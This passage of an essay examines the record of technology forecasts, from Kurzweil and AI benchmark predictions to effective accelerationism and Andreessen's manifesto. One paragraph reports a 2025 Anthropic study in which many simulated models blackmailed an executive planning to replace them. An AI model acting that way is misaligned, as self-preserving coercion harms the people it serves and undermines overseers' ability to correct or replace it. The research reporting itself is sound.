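|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers' figures combine "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false". The graders could not decide most of the remaining forecasts. Luu's 7% is four forecasts out of 59, which rises to seven out of 62, or about 11%, if he includes some doubtful cases.

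Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy is much better than chance, because a specific claim about the world ten years ahead can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. That is plausible, but nobody had calculated the accuracy expected by chance, or how well an ordinary engineer would have done in 1999. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities. If he had given every forecast for 2009 a 90% chance, his Brier score would have been about 0.43 on the first group's definite verdicts, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

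Luu thinks even the volunteers' figures for 2019 are too favourable, because they are shares of all the grades given and volunteers could skip any statement they liked. When he averaged the grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". But averaging has its own bias, because it moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, whichever way most volunteers voted. If four-fifths of the volunteers call a statement true and the rest call it false, its average on the five-point scale is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Similarly, only 32 statements rounded to "false", although 52% of the grades were "false".

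The number of forecasts also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives a hit rate of 50%, though the second was much easier to get right. Counting related forecasts separately can also exaggerate a record. Predictions that laptops, phones and supercomputers will all get faster are closer to one prediction than three.

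### "Cables are disappearing"

One of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 shows how much a grade can depend on wording. He wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that computers would use short-distance wireless to communicate with mice, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard."

Kurzweil marked this prediction correct because wireless connections such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading, and he pointed out that he had not said cables would already be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. They agree on most of the facts, but Kurzweil takes "are disappearing" to describe a trend that has begun, while Luu takes it to describe one that is well advanced. The prediction's second sentence favours Luu, since in 2009 most people still connected their displays, and many their keyboards and printers, with cables, though a fair grader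 could give some credit for wireless mice.

Kurzweil could have avoided the dispute by predicting with 80% confidence that more than half of the computer mice sold in the United States in 2009 would be wireless, though that prediction would have been less exciting and might have been wrong.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* raises the same difficulty with his later forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. They did disappear in the sense that people carried them in their pockets as phones. But Kurzweil had described displays built into glasses and electronics woven into clothes that together would surround the user with virtual reality, and very few people had those.

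Loose wording does not explain every generous grade. Kurzweil's prediction that people would create most text by dictation set a clear threshold. He marked it as partially correct, although his own discussion concedes that dictated text was not the majority.

Kurzweil is more persuasive on dates. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM was then building one for 2012. A critic called the forecast "laughably wrong", but a forecast of 2050 would have been much further off. An error of a few years matters little to a reader who wants a general picture of the future, but it matters a lot to a business. Kurzweil writes that he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

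Kurzweil's accuracy also varies by field. The volunteers who graded his forecasts for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or convincing artificial touch and presence, and they marked all five false. A reader of Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil did much better on software. Speech recognition and automatic translation became useful in everyday conversation shortly before 2019, which few people could have predicted from the programs that existed in 1999.

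Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have done worst. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He estimated that the annual gain was then almost half a year, but Luu finds that it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, which does not make old people live indefinitely. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. In the Korean newspaper report *Kurzweil: "Deaths from Ageing Will Disappear After 2032"*, Cha (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that people now get back four months of life expectancy for each year they live, and will get back the full year in 2032.

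### Human-level AI by 2029

By contrast, Kurzweil has not changed his best-known prediction, made in 1999, that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. According to Mediafax's *The "Prophet" of the Singularity*, his 2024 book keeps that date and his 2045 date for the singularity, when he expects people to have merged with far more powerful machines.

In 2002 Kurzweil also bet on a version of his 2029 forecast. He and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way for a machine to show intelligence, by convincing people in a written conversation that it was human. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the detailed rules for the bet, which the Long Now Foundation administers.

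Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, from a prediction market, states that only a test arranged by the foundation can settle the bet. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. That result doesn't count toward the bet, which requires a much harder test of two-hour interviews with determined judges.

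The bet was still open in October 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in October 2025 gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Many experts in 1999 would have thought this absurdly high. But winning the bet would not confirm all his predictions for 2029, because a program could pass for a human in conversation and still be unable to do many human jobs. Kurzweil has already argued that his vision would be essentially correct even if a computer failed the test in 2029 and passed in 2033, as happens in a film he made. He would then be right about the general trend, but Kapor would still deserve to win the bet.

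### Larger studies of technology forecasts

Kurzweil is one unusually bold forecaster, so several researchers have examined larger collections of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list. According to a review of the study by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the experts worked independently and used a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time. In computing and communications, about 80% met that standard, so forecasts in the other fields did much worse than the overall result suggests.

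Military forecasts showed a similar pattern. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) asked a panel to grade forecasts that writers had made in the 1990s for 2020. The panel found them quite accurate overall, but considerably more so for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

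The results of both studies probably have the same explanation. The price of computing fell steadily for decades, so forecasters could ask what people would do with cheaper chips. Software is also easy to copy once it works, whereas a new drug has to pass clinical trials and a new aircraft needs factories and runways. Some computer technologies are still hard to predict. Kurzweil's virtual reality, for example, depended on comfortable displays and on people wanting to wear them, as well as on cheap chips.

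*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of published forecasts affected their accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Events were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later, which counts against the view that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

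Kurzweil's hit rate fell from 42% for ten-year forecasts to 24% for twenty-year ones. The twenty-year forecasts, which were for 2019, were also more ambitious, so time alone may not explain the fall. Accuracy seems to disappear sooner in politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tested hundreds of experts, found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Luu suggests that technology is easier to forecast because many questions are only about whether an existing trend will continue. For example, someone in 1980 could reasonably expect computers to become smaller and faster, but hardly anyone could have predicted the month when the Arab Spring would begin.

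The most favorable audit may be Arb Research's 2022 study of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected forecasts from the writers' non-fiction and interviews, sorted them into clearly right, clearly wrong, and ambiguous or nearly right, and offered money to anyone who found a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study and wrote about it on his blog, Cold Takes, thought that Asimov did best, that Clarke was right about as often but with less impressive successes, and that Heinlein did worst. He concluded that the record of such futurists seemed "fine", though he conceded that there is no clear benchmark for this.

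Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses, the middle category, out of his accuracy calculation instead of counting them as misses. If 40 forecasts are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, the hit rate is 50% when near misses are left out and 40% when they count as misses. Luu also found that Arb had marked some statements "unambiguously right" that could hardly have been wrong, such as one that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Even after correcting for near misses, he expects the three writers to score well above the futurists he graded, who include the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and the trend forecaster Patrick Dixon (10%).

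Luu thinks the forecasters who did better knew their subject in detail and made a habit of studying their own mistakes. He gives a score of 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, and praises the internal memos about the internet that Bill Gates and his colleagues wrote at Microsoft in the 1990s. Luu admits that he chose these successful examples from memory, so they may just be the experts whose forecasts turned out well. Steve Ballmer, also at Microsoft and just as well informed, said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share.

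Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, doubted how much these exercises could show. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he observed that old forecasts are often too vague to grade and rarely include probabilities. It is also hard to tell how difficult a forecast was when it was made, and many futurists were trying to entertain or provoke, so their errors do not show how accurate careful forecasters could be. These are strong reasons to distrust any particular hit rate, but they matter less for comparisons within one study, where the same judges graded every field, and information technology's advantage over other fields appears in several studies.

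### Forecasts about AI

Early forecasts about AI were mostly too bold. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists both, along with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Like the collections of old newspaper promises, it cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because its editors looked for failures. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, closely examined five famous cases, including Kurzweil's book and the 1955 proposal for a Dartmouth College summer workshop aimed at rapid progress on machine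 intelligence. They found that experts were generally overconfident and their dates for AI were unreliable.

More recently, many experts have underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems, but it solved 50%.

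The Forecasting Research Institute found similar errors in its 2022 forecasting tournament. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on average gave this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard. The two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

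These errors are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimated one general improvement in AI would get many benchmarks wrong at once. Ten bad forecasts may therefore reflect only one mistake. Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including cheap hydrogen made with clean electricity, so the results don't show a general tendency to underestimate technology. A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how useful the systems will be, since a model that solves set problems may do badly on a real project with unclear instructions.

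Some bold forecasts predicted more progress over the same period than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over most AI research in 2027 and becoming far more capable than humans soon afterwards. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its forecasts for 2025. It estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, two years of predicted progress would take about three. Like Kurzweil, the group graded its own forecasts, but it published a specific figure showing that progress had been slower than it predicted.

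The mathematics experts underestimated the speed of AI progress by more than *AI 2027* overestimated it. The experts put the odds at least ten to one against an event that then happened, whereas the progress *AI 2027* predicted took about 50% longer than forecast. Its forecasts for 2027 and beyond may not be as accurate, because they assume that AI will speed up its own development.

### Warnings that did not come true

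Pessimistic forecasts should be checked in the same way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI systems now match or outperform radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as detecting particular abnormalities in scans. But American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, because hospitals still needed more radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had been thinking only about image analysis.

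His forecast was partly right about what AI could do but wrong about what hospitals would need. Radiologists also decide which scans to take, discuss results with other doctors and perform procedures. If hospitals had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for a diagnosis.

A warning about a small risk is harder to grade. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it was worried about misuse. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave no probability, so its warning can't be scored. If it had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, the absence of misuse would have been the expected result and the warning would get a good Brier score, even though many people have treated it as a false alarm.

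Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Paul Ehrlich, who later lost the bet on metals, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s", much as Kurzweil later moved his predicted dates for longer lifespans.

Nearly all of these forecasts, right or wrong, are about when a technology will arrive. Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing are among the few about benefits that have both a date and an obvious measure, and they have failed so far. In the same April 2026 interview, he said that the benefits of AI would overwhelm its harms. That claim is much closer to what most people mean by techno-optimism, but it has no date, measure or probability. The record of AI capability forecasts is therefore a good reason to take rapid progress seriously, but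 only indirect evidence about whether that progress will be good for people. Forecasts of economic growth and jobs are more directly relevant to that question.

### When optimism changes the outcome

Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* describes the irrationality critique, the view of many academics that techno-optimism is a kind of faith with little basis in fact. Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, gave supporters of the critique a good example in 2019 when he said of climate change that "you can invent your way out of any box", because no evidence could justify the word "any". The 86% score Kurzweil gave his own forecasts also fits the critique, since he interpreted them far more favourably than other people did.

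The forecasting record only partly supports the critics, however. Solar modellers and mathematics experts were far too pessimistic, even though they had seemed more reasonable than the optimists who turned out to be right. Showing that some optimists are biased does not show that optimism is false or that their critics are unbiased.

Danaher responds by defending an optimism based on what people can do. If it is possible but not certain that the good will prevail, and human effort can make it more likely, then a person who believes in that possibility has a reason to work for it, and the work may help bring it about. Danaher notes that pessimism has no matching advantage, since nobody wants to help bring about the bad outcome. William James made a similar point in the 1890s with the example of a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap, and who will hesitate and fall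 unless he trusts himself to make it.

Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double regularly, came true partly because enough people believed it and treated it as a target. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published a roadmap based on the expected rate, and Luu recalls that companies raced to beat it. Suppliers could develop equipment for the next generation of chips because they expected customers to be ready for it.

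Forecasts like this are a problem for the Brier score, which works best when the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success if everybody expects it to fail, and that confidence attracts money and talent. If a trusted forecaster announces a probability *p*, let the true chance become 0.2 + 0.5*p*:

| Announced chance | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
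| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 65% | 0.29 |

Only the forecaster who says 40% correctly accounts for the effect of her own forecast. The forecaster who says 90% gets the worst score, even though she does the most to help the project succeed. Saying 0% earns the best score, but that forecast is false and makes failure more likely. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore have a reason to discourage people. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever confidence affects the result enough.

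A good record therefore does not always mean foresight. When an influential investor predicts that a technology will succeed and then funds it, the success may owe more to the money than to the investor's judgement. A useful warning can also count as a failed prediction if it leads people to fix the problem. Conditional forecasts partly solve this. For example, a forecaster can estimate the chance of cheap carbon removal by 2040 with $10 billion of public research, and the chance without it. People can then grade the estimate for whichever policy the government adopts, and the gap between the two estimates shows how much difference she thinks the funding would make.

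Danaher's reply defends a modest optimist against the charge of irrationality, but if optimism is a commitment to make things go well, the outcome of a forecast does not refute it and does little to support it. The reply also does not justify exaggerating the odds. James's climber has no other way off the mountain, but most people choosing a technology have alternatives and need honest probabilities to compare them. Confidence can also reduce the chance of success when success depends on caution, as when an engineer who is sure that a bridge will hold skips the test that would have found a crack.

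## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Kurzweil tried to predict when powerful AI would arrive. In 2022 and 2023, the founders of effective accelerationism and the investor Marc Andreessen argued that people should build it sooner. The founders appealed to physics, while Andreessen cited economic history and the lives that AI could save.

### How effective accelerationism began

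In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that some of his peers liked the idea and others asked what it was. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who also founded the AI start-up Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless.

In a live audio discussion in March 2023, Verdon described how the movement began (diyhpl.us, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). He said he had met a user called bayeslord and a few others in similar discussions, where they talked about the meaning of life and made fun of AI safety and effective altruists. Effective altruists look for the best ways to do good with limited resources, and many work on the risks of AI. Andreessen took part in the March discussion, three months before he published his first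 long essay on AI.

### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with free energy, or energy that can do work. They cite the physicist Jeremy England, who has proposed that matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy from its surroundings and release it as heat. They think life spread because it does this well, and that evolution and intelligence made it better at this, since cleverer animals find more food. People then form companies and states, which compete for resources. Markets move resources to whichever of these uses them best, so Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism a form of intelligence.

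They expect the process to end in a "technocapital singularity" and want to speed it up. They say e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.

The physics is weaker than they suggest. They rely on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form is

chance of a process / chance of the same process in reverse = *e*^*σ*,

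where *σ* is the entropy the process produces, roughly a measure of how far it has spread energy out and made it useless. If *σ* is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't rank different futures. A log releases a lot of heat if it burns, and the smoke and ash will never turn back into a log. The log may still sit in a shed for thirty years, because whether it burns depends on whether anything sets it alight.

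Jezos and bayeslord also borrow a theorem from biology to defend free markets. Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members' fitness varies more. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and half of firms growing at 6%. The average is 4% and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, so average growth rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year as the faster firms become a larger part of the economy. If every firm grew at 4%, average growth would not rise. Jezos and bayeslord infer that regulators slow progress by reducing variety. They add, much as Hayek did, that no central authority can understand a complex society well enough to control it.

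Variety is useful when a failed experiment harms only the people who tried it. People who fear advanced AI worry about an experiment that could kill the whole population, which Fisher's theorem does not cover. "Fitness" in the theorem also means only success at reproducing, which need not benefit anyone.

### From what physics favours to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, it would describe only what tends to happen. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things. The doctor might know a lot about nitrogen cycles, but that knowledge would give the woman no reason to die.

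Jezos and bayeslord also switch halfway through from a physical claim about turning free energy into entropy to a moral claim about turning it into "utility". Entropy and utility are different, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy and very little utility.

Treating the future as the universe's will raises a further difficulty. If physics guarantees a larger and smarter civilisation, nobody needs to accelerate anything, but if people can prevent it, somebody has to give them a reason to choose growth. Verdon has since accepted that people have a choice. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he says that memes are "upstream of capital and technology" and that he started the movement to shape culture. This is much closer to Danaher's agency-based optimism than to an argument from thermodynamics.

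The movement's best reply appeals to what people value instead of the will of the universe. Anyone who values conscious life presumably wants it to last, and life that depends on one planet could easily end. Societies that learn, grow and find new sources of energy are more likely to survive than those that don't, so anyone who wants conscious life to last has a reason to support growth. Jezos and bayeslord make a version of this argument when they say that people should seek resources beyond the solar system to preserve life and intelligence. The argument avoids the doctor's mistake because it uses facts about survival only to decide how to protect something people already value.

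This is a good argument for growth over centuries, but a much weaker one for building AI as fast as possible this decade. If the aim is for conscious life to last, a few years' delay does little harm compared with an accident that ends it. Competition also favors whatever survives, which might not be anything people value and could be machines that have no use for humans.

Jezos and bayeslord would not necessarily mind being replaced. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect intelligence to spread to the stars in machines. They want those machines to be conscious, but they dismiss the danger of unconscious "zombie" intelligence because they think it would lose to the conscious kind. That is a guess, and chess programs already beat every human player though few people think they are conscious.

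Some critics accuse e/acc's supporters of being happy for AI to kill everyone. A defender in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this a smear, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The defender thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets will make AI serve people. Markets probably will in ordinary cases, since customers stop paying for products that don't work. They are less reliable at preventing disasters. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners would not bear the full cost of an accident that killed millions.

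### The debt to Nick Land

In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The phrase "technocapital singularity" also comes from Land's 1994 essay *Meltdown*. He described capitalism as a runaway process that uses people for as long as it needs them, and wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

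The founders of e/acc kept Land's account of capitalism but are much more cheerful about the result. Land's view of the result follows more naturally from their premises. If selection favours whatever captures energy best, people will survive only as long as they are useful to the process or can control it, and the founders oppose most attempts to control it. Critics also bring up Land's later hostility to democracy, but a person can borrow his account of capitalism without sharing his politics.

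### "Why AI Will Save the World"

After Mosaic, Andreessen co-founded Netscape, and he now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the premise that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from their jobs to their health. He predicts that AI will give everyone more intelligence to use, with an endlessly patient tutor for every child and an expert assistant for every scientist, doctor and political leader.

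Andreessen then answers five fears. He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control. He thinks rules against harmful output would grow into general censorship, as he believes happened on social media. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. He doubts that it will enrich only its owners, because a company makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible. He also notes that anyone could already use leading chatbots for free. He accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but replies that their crimes are already illegal and that governments can use AI for defence.

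His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI and use it to control people. He therefore wants American companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no special protection for the largest ones. He also wants the government to help the West win, which is a bigger role for the state than readers might expect from a free-market optimist.

Critics mostly attacked his answer to the first fear. In *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, Dawson objects that a system does not have to want anything to act against human interests. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in less than an hour, before its human owners could stop it.

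Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, agreed that technology had greatly improved people's lives. But he thought Andreessen had not explained how people would keep control of a system that might be more powerful than any human. Some of Andreessen's defenders replied that language models were statistical programs and would not develop into anything autonomous.

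Andreessen also asked what observation could prove the fear of AI wrong, which is a fair question. Researchers have since found ways to test parts of that fear. In 2025 Anthropic gave sixteen leading models control of email accounts in simulated companies, and found that many would blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers designed the situations to leave few other options, so the result provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice, and even less about extinction. But it is evidence against the claim that a program must be alive before it will act against the people in charge of it.

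In his published notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs noticed that its description of AI keeps changing. Andreessen says AI is infinitely compassionate and may be the best thing civilisation has ever created when he discusses its benefits, but no more likely to come alive than a toaster when he discusses its dangers. These descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, since a program could seem compassionate without being alive. But anything powerful enough to cure all diseases is powerful enough to do serious harm, whether or not it is alive.

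### The manifesto, step by step

Andreessen published a broader statement, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on 16 October 2023. Fortune (2023) counted about 5,200 words in fifteen parts, with 113 uses of "We believe". In *Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimism*, Gans compared it to a love letter to technology.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) begins with growth. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that societies which stop growing fall into conflict and decay. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources has "sharp limits", so only technology can keep growth going for ever. (Julian Simon, whom Andreessen lists as one of his "patron saints", would have disputed the limits on resources.)

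Andreessen then argues that technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". His examples include the Green Revolution for hunger, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics.

He then argues that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Following Hayek, he says that central planners lack the knowledge to run one. He adds that competition prevents monopolies and that most of an invention's value goes to its users. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Land. In this machine, lower prices leave people with more money to spend on new things. Unlike Land, he insists that the machine works for people.

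Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and advocates it to make sure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. This makes sense if the law is a trend that depends on people's efforts, as Moore's law did, rather than a law of nature.

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He reasons that if technology solves problems and intelligence produces technology, AI should speed up progress in every field at once. He expects AI and cheap energy together to make physical goods as cheap as pencils and to let the population grow to 50 billion or more. He concludes that slowing AI will lead to deaths. He also lists his enemies, which include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it.

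Andreessen puts "We believe" in front of predictions, moral views and statements of fact alike, and readers need different evidence for each:

| Andreessen's statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators keep about 2% of the value they create | Fact | Better estimates of their profits |
| American carbon emissions per person are lower than 100 years ago | Fact | Emissions records |
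| If energy and intelligence become almost free, so will goods | Conditional forecast | Goods that stay expensive anyway |
| The population can grow to 50 billion | Forecast without a date | Very little |
| More technology can solve any material problem | Forecast without a date | Nothing, since a solution may always come later |
| Slowing AI costs lives | Forecast | Evidence that a slowdown prevented more deaths than it caused |
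| Causing such deaths is a form of murder | Value | Moral argument |
| Advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things people can do | Value | Moral argument |

### Checking the facts

The 2% figure comes from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copy a new product, competition lowers the price, and buyers get most of the gain. Andreessen reports the estimate correctly, but it is an average that depends on assumptions about how quickly competitors catch up. The data end before the rise of today's largest internet companies. The estimate also counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so investors earn more than 2% suggests, and it does not subtract harms such as pollution.

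Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But if the figure is right, it is also a reason to doubt that markets fund enough research. A company would not start a $10 million project worth $100 million to society if it expected to keep only $2.2 million. A government that cared about the full benefit to society should pay for it.

He is right that Americans emit less carbon dioxide per person than they did a century ago. Their emissions from fossil fuels were about 17 tonnes per person in 1923 and about 14 or 15 tonnes a century later. He says this happened "even without nuclear power", but reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. The population also tripled, so total emissions, which matter more for the climate, grew to about two and a half times their 1923 level.

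Andreessen is wrong about the origin of the precautionary principle. He writes that people invented it to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to German laws against air pollution in the early 1970s. He also says that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, but rising costs and overestimated demand held it back too.

The biggest numerical error is in the June essay, where Andreessen says that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Someone who lived on the equivalent of $1 a day in 2000 BC had $365 a year, and 10,000 times that is $3.65 million. Average world income today is around $20,000, so the rise is closer to fiftyfold. The improvement has been far larger for a few goods, such as artificial light. Correcting the figure barely weakens his argument, because a fiftyfold rise in income is still extraordinary.

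### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". The serious point behind this is that officials have a reason to be too cautious. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims have names and their families complain, but if it delays a good drug, nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Somebody should therefore speak for the people who die waiting.

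But the word "any" makes the claim too strong. Delaying an AI system that writes advertisements would probably cause no deaths, and a delay that prevented a fatal accident would save lives. Andreessen also gives no estimate of how many people AI will save or how soon, although several economists have since tried to calculate the harm from delay.

"Murder" is the wrong word too, because it normally means killing someone on purpose. If it also covers deaths that follow from a well-meant policy, it covers a developer who releases an AI system too early and causes a disaster. Each side could then call the other murderers, and they would still have to compare the likely number of deaths, which brings them back to Königs's question about the odds.

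### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Andreessen argues from technology's long record of success, and his critics question whether that record applies to AI. People could learn from their mistakes with electric light or air conditioning because no single mistake could kill everyone. If a sufficiently powerful AI system escapes human control, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

Andreessen replies that people have greeted every important technology with panic, and refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about technologies such as bicycles and radio. Jacobs asks about the warnings that came true. One such warning came in 1925, when Alice Hamilton, a doctor at Harvard University, said that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and the American government only began to phase it out in the 1970s. A collection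 of false alarms can't show how often such warnings are wrong, and archives of failed predictions have the same limitation.

The example of leaded petrol also supports the criticism that many gains from technology needed regulation. Petrol was useful for decades before governments made it less poisonous. Cars became much safer after 1966, when the United States began setting national safety standards, although better roads and medicine helped too. Two of Andreessen's examples, the internet and the Green Revolution, owed a lot to institutions outside the market. The Rockefeller Foundation and several governments paid for much of the research behind the Green Revolution.

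Andreessen could reply that regulation often ends up protecting large companies. He compares campaigners for AI rules to the Baptists who supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, and companies that would profit from the rules to the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally. He also says the biggest banks helped shape the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, and then grew bigger. This is a real danger, and a good reason to avoid rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. But removing the rules would not fix the problem if the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with lead.

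Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto supports him. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, central planning and most of the usual reasons for regulating technology. A reader could accept everything Andreessen says about vaccines and electric light and still reject all of those positions.

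### The charge of religion

Disconnect's *The Religion of Techno-Optimism* describes people like Andreessen as prophets who promise a future of wonders. Plenty of religious language supports the comparison. Andreessen says he has come to bring "the good news" and ends with a list of patron saints, among them Land, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The founders of e/acc write about "having faith" in the process of adaptation, and Verdon has called the movement both a "meta-religion" and "not a cult". In the March 2023 discussion, one speaker said these ideas had rescued them from the belief that nothing matters because the universe will eventually run down. Even an admirer who shared the manifesto from Andreessen's Substack page asked whether the ideology was slowly becoming a religion.

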